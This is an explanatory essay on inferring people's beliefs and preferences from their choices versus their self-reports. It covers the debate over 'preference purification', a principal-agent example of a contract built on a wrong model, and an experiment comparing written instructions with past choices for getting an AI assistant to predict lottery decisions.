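Bets for money can reveal her belief. If she is indifferent between a 45% chance of $1 if the coin lands tails and a 55% chance of $1 if it lands heads, she must think the probability of tails is 55%. This assumes that her utility for money does not depend on which outcome occurs, which is easy to accept for a coin but not, as Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge, for an investor betting on the stock market.

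The woman may also say that tails is "due" after so many heads. Her self-report then accurately describes a false belief. A modeller who wants to predict her next bet should use her 55%, while one choosing fruit for her should use 50% and give her blueberries whenever possible.

Sometimes more than one mistake could explain the same behaviour. In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman says that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would choose that now, but she asks for them during labour. Her later choice is better for her if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she had judged the pain correctly and couldn't keep to her plan. Whether to help her stick to the plan therefore depends on which mistake she made. Köszegi and Rabin suggest choosing between the explanations by looking at other behaviour, where their predictions may differ.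 For example, women who have already given birth should be less likely to underestimate the pain.

### Whether there is a consistent preference to find

Correcting the mistakes in someone's choices reveals her preference only if she has one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who make such corrections, including Köszegi and Rabin, treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no psychological evidence for this inner agent.

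Their main example is Joe, who takes whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently, cake or fruit. To find his true preference, we might ask what he would take if he had perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. This improved Joe, whom they call SuperReasoner, knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no error in taking whichever is more prominent, so his choices can depend on the display just as Joe's do.

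Real choices raise the same problem. In one experiment, students who had received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether the first figure is too high or the second too low.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman defends the search for corrected preferences. Beck recounts Hausman's example in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2022): a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar is bad for it and regrets her occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, without supposing that a rational agent exists inside her.

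That argument relies heavily on her self-reports of concern and regret. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that such reports can depend on context too. Joe regrets eating cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he may say just as sincerely that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. If we asked him which occasion shows his true self, his answer might also depend on where we asked.

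Beck offers defenders a more general reply. He says a person's corrected preferences are the ones she would have if she met the requirements of *structural rationality*, which concern whether her attitudes fit together. This defines the preferences by a standard she accepts rather than as the output of a mental process, so it needs no inner agent and answers the charge of bad psychology. But it may not give a unique result, since Joe would be consistent whether he always took fruit or always took cake.

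The objection is much weaker in the coin example, where the modeller corrects a belief about something that has a right answer. Infante and colleagues accept a similar correction for people who buy identical electricity on a more expensive tariff. They object more strongly to attributing false beliefs to people who only choose *as if* they held them. Someone who has just read that a prize has a 1% chance may choose as if the chance were higher, but he will still say 1% if asked. The woman with the coin, by contrast, will say that tails is more likely. Self-reports can therefore help distinguish people who hold a false belief from people who only choose as if they did.

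Infante and colleagues also say that the doctor with the unconscious patient may adjust the patient's inconsistent answers to fit a usable model, a process they call *regularisation*, but shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. This is honest, though Beck points out that a model adjusted to the planner's standards is weaker evidence about what is good for the person.

### What a wrong model can cost

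Some modellers use fitted beliefs and utilities to influence the agent. *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* (Grant and Karni, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. A concert producer hires an advertising agency, which secretly chooses between a narrow campaign and a wide one. After a narrow campaign, demand is equally likely to be high, moderate or low, bringing in $200, $100 or $30. A wide campaign rules out low demand and leaves the other two equally likely, but it costs the agency 3 units of utility instead of 1.

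The agency's utility from a payment is proportional to the payment's square root. It also envies the producer, so compared with when demand is high, money is worth 1.5 times as much to it when demand is moderate and 2.5 times as much when demand is low. The producer doesn't know about the envy and makes the usual assumption that money has the same value in every state. From the agency's bets, she infers that it assigns probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% to high, moderate and low demand. The agency actually thinks all three are equally likely.

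Using these figures, the producer offers the agency $16 unless demand is low, in which case it gets nothing.

| | Narrow campaign | Wide campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's utility, according to the producer's model | 1 | 1 |
| Agency's actual utility | 2.33 | 2 |
| Producer's average profit | $99 | $134 |

The producer calculates that $16 is just enough to make the agency willing to run the wide campaign. But she overestimates how likely the agency thinks it is to go unpaid after a narrow campaign, so the agency runs the narrow one. She would have made more, $109 on average, by paying $1 for a narrow campaign in the first place. With the right model, she could have offered about $23 for the wide campaign and kept about $127.

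In Grant and Karni's second case, the producer gets the agency's beliefs right but its utilities wrong. The agency's envy now gives it 1 extra unit of utility when demand is moderate and 2 when it is low, whatever it earns. Its bets can't reveal this because, unlike a campaign, they don't change demand. The producer offers $36 for the wide campaign, the agency again runs the narrow one, and her average profit is $86. Grant and Karni say that the agency's action isn't in her best interest, but on their figures the wide campaign would have cost her $56.25 and left her only about $94. Her mistake was to pay $36 for a narrow campaign that the agency would have run for $1.

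In the first case, the producer could have discovered the problem by asking the agency how likely low demand was after a narrow campaign. An honest answer of one in three would have contradicted her fitted 50%. In the second case, the fitted and reported beliefs agree, so she would have needed to ask how the agency felt about her profits, and it might not have told her. The usual assumption becomes harmful when she uses it to design a contract, though as Grant and Karni point out, it does no harm if she only wants to describe the agency's own choices between bets.

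### Showing an assistant what you want

People who delegate decisions to an AI system face the reverse problem of conveying their own preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of doing so. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries (gambles with stated prizes and probabilities). Each person then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them, while still able to see their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries. Their bonus could depend on the AI's decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

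The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly. They also fitted an expected-utility model to each person's first 13 choices.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
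| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using the expected-utility model | 75% |

Choices beat written instructions by three percentage points, a small but statistically reliable difference. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so text can carry the necessary information. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. But Claude worked out its instructions from the 13 choices, so its success doesn't show that people knew their preferences well enough to describe them. The experiment also somewhat favoured choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Written instructions might do better when an assistant faces a new kind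 of decision.

Written instructions predicted better for 28% of people and choices for 46%, with the rest tied. Some of this variation must be chance, since one question out of 13 could decide which did better. People were also poor at judging which method predicted them better. Among those for whom one method was more accurate, 56% picked it when they had to choose, which is not reliably more than half.

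The advantage of choices was about one percentage point for people whose first choices showed no violations of expected utility, and about seven points for those with the most violations. The questions testing for violations were versions of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many choose the certain $500,000 and then the 10% chance of $2.5 million, which violates the sure-thing principle.

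Infante and colleagues recount that Savage, who had proposed that principle, made the same choices himself. After thinking it over, he decided his second choice was an error and reversed it. An assistant that learned from his original choices would probably have predicted his next unreflective answer well, but it would have repeated what he considered a mistake. Written instructions to follow his principle would have served him better by his own judgement. The match rates in Ellis and Huang's experiment measure prediction, so they don't show which method serves people's interests better.

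### Checks before a verdict

A fitted model and a self-report may disagree because of how the modeller measured them. The modeller should first test the model on new choices and compare its accuracy with that of predictions made without any information about the agent. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, accuracy was 74%, but Claude reached 65% with no information about the person. A model that is only slightly more accurate than such a baseline is weak evidence against what someone says about herself. Some of the new choices should also be of a different kind from the old ones, particularly if the modeller plans to use the model in new situations.

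Next, the modeller should fit other decision rules, since many people don't use a weighted sum and a wrong rule can still predict well. Ellis and Huang, for example, got similar results from expected utility and from prospect theory, which differ on how people treat probabilities.

The modeller should also elicit both the choices and the self-report in more than one way. Infante and colleagues describe pairs of options for which people tend to choose one but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. Neither method is obviously biased. If the self-report conflicts with the choices but agrees with the prices, the modeller has found only a difference between two tasks, and can't yet say that the person is wrong about herself. The language model used can matter too. When Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4, people's choices still predicted better than their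 written instructions, but instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote no longer beat the ones people wrote.

Both the choice task and the self-report should allow a neutral answer. If only the self-report does, Joe must choose between cake and fruit even when he has no preference, and his honest report that he prefers neither will look like a failure of self-knowledge.

Finally, the modeller should test whether an outside observer can be as accurate as the agent's self-report. The observer could be another person who sees the same choices or, for a language model, the same model answering about AI agents in general. Ellis and Huang's 65% baseline serves a similar purpose. People's written instructions raised accuracy six points above it, so the instructions gave Claude some information about the particular person. If an agent's self-report is no more accurate than an observer's guess, the modeller shouldn't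 give it extra weight just because it comes from the agent.
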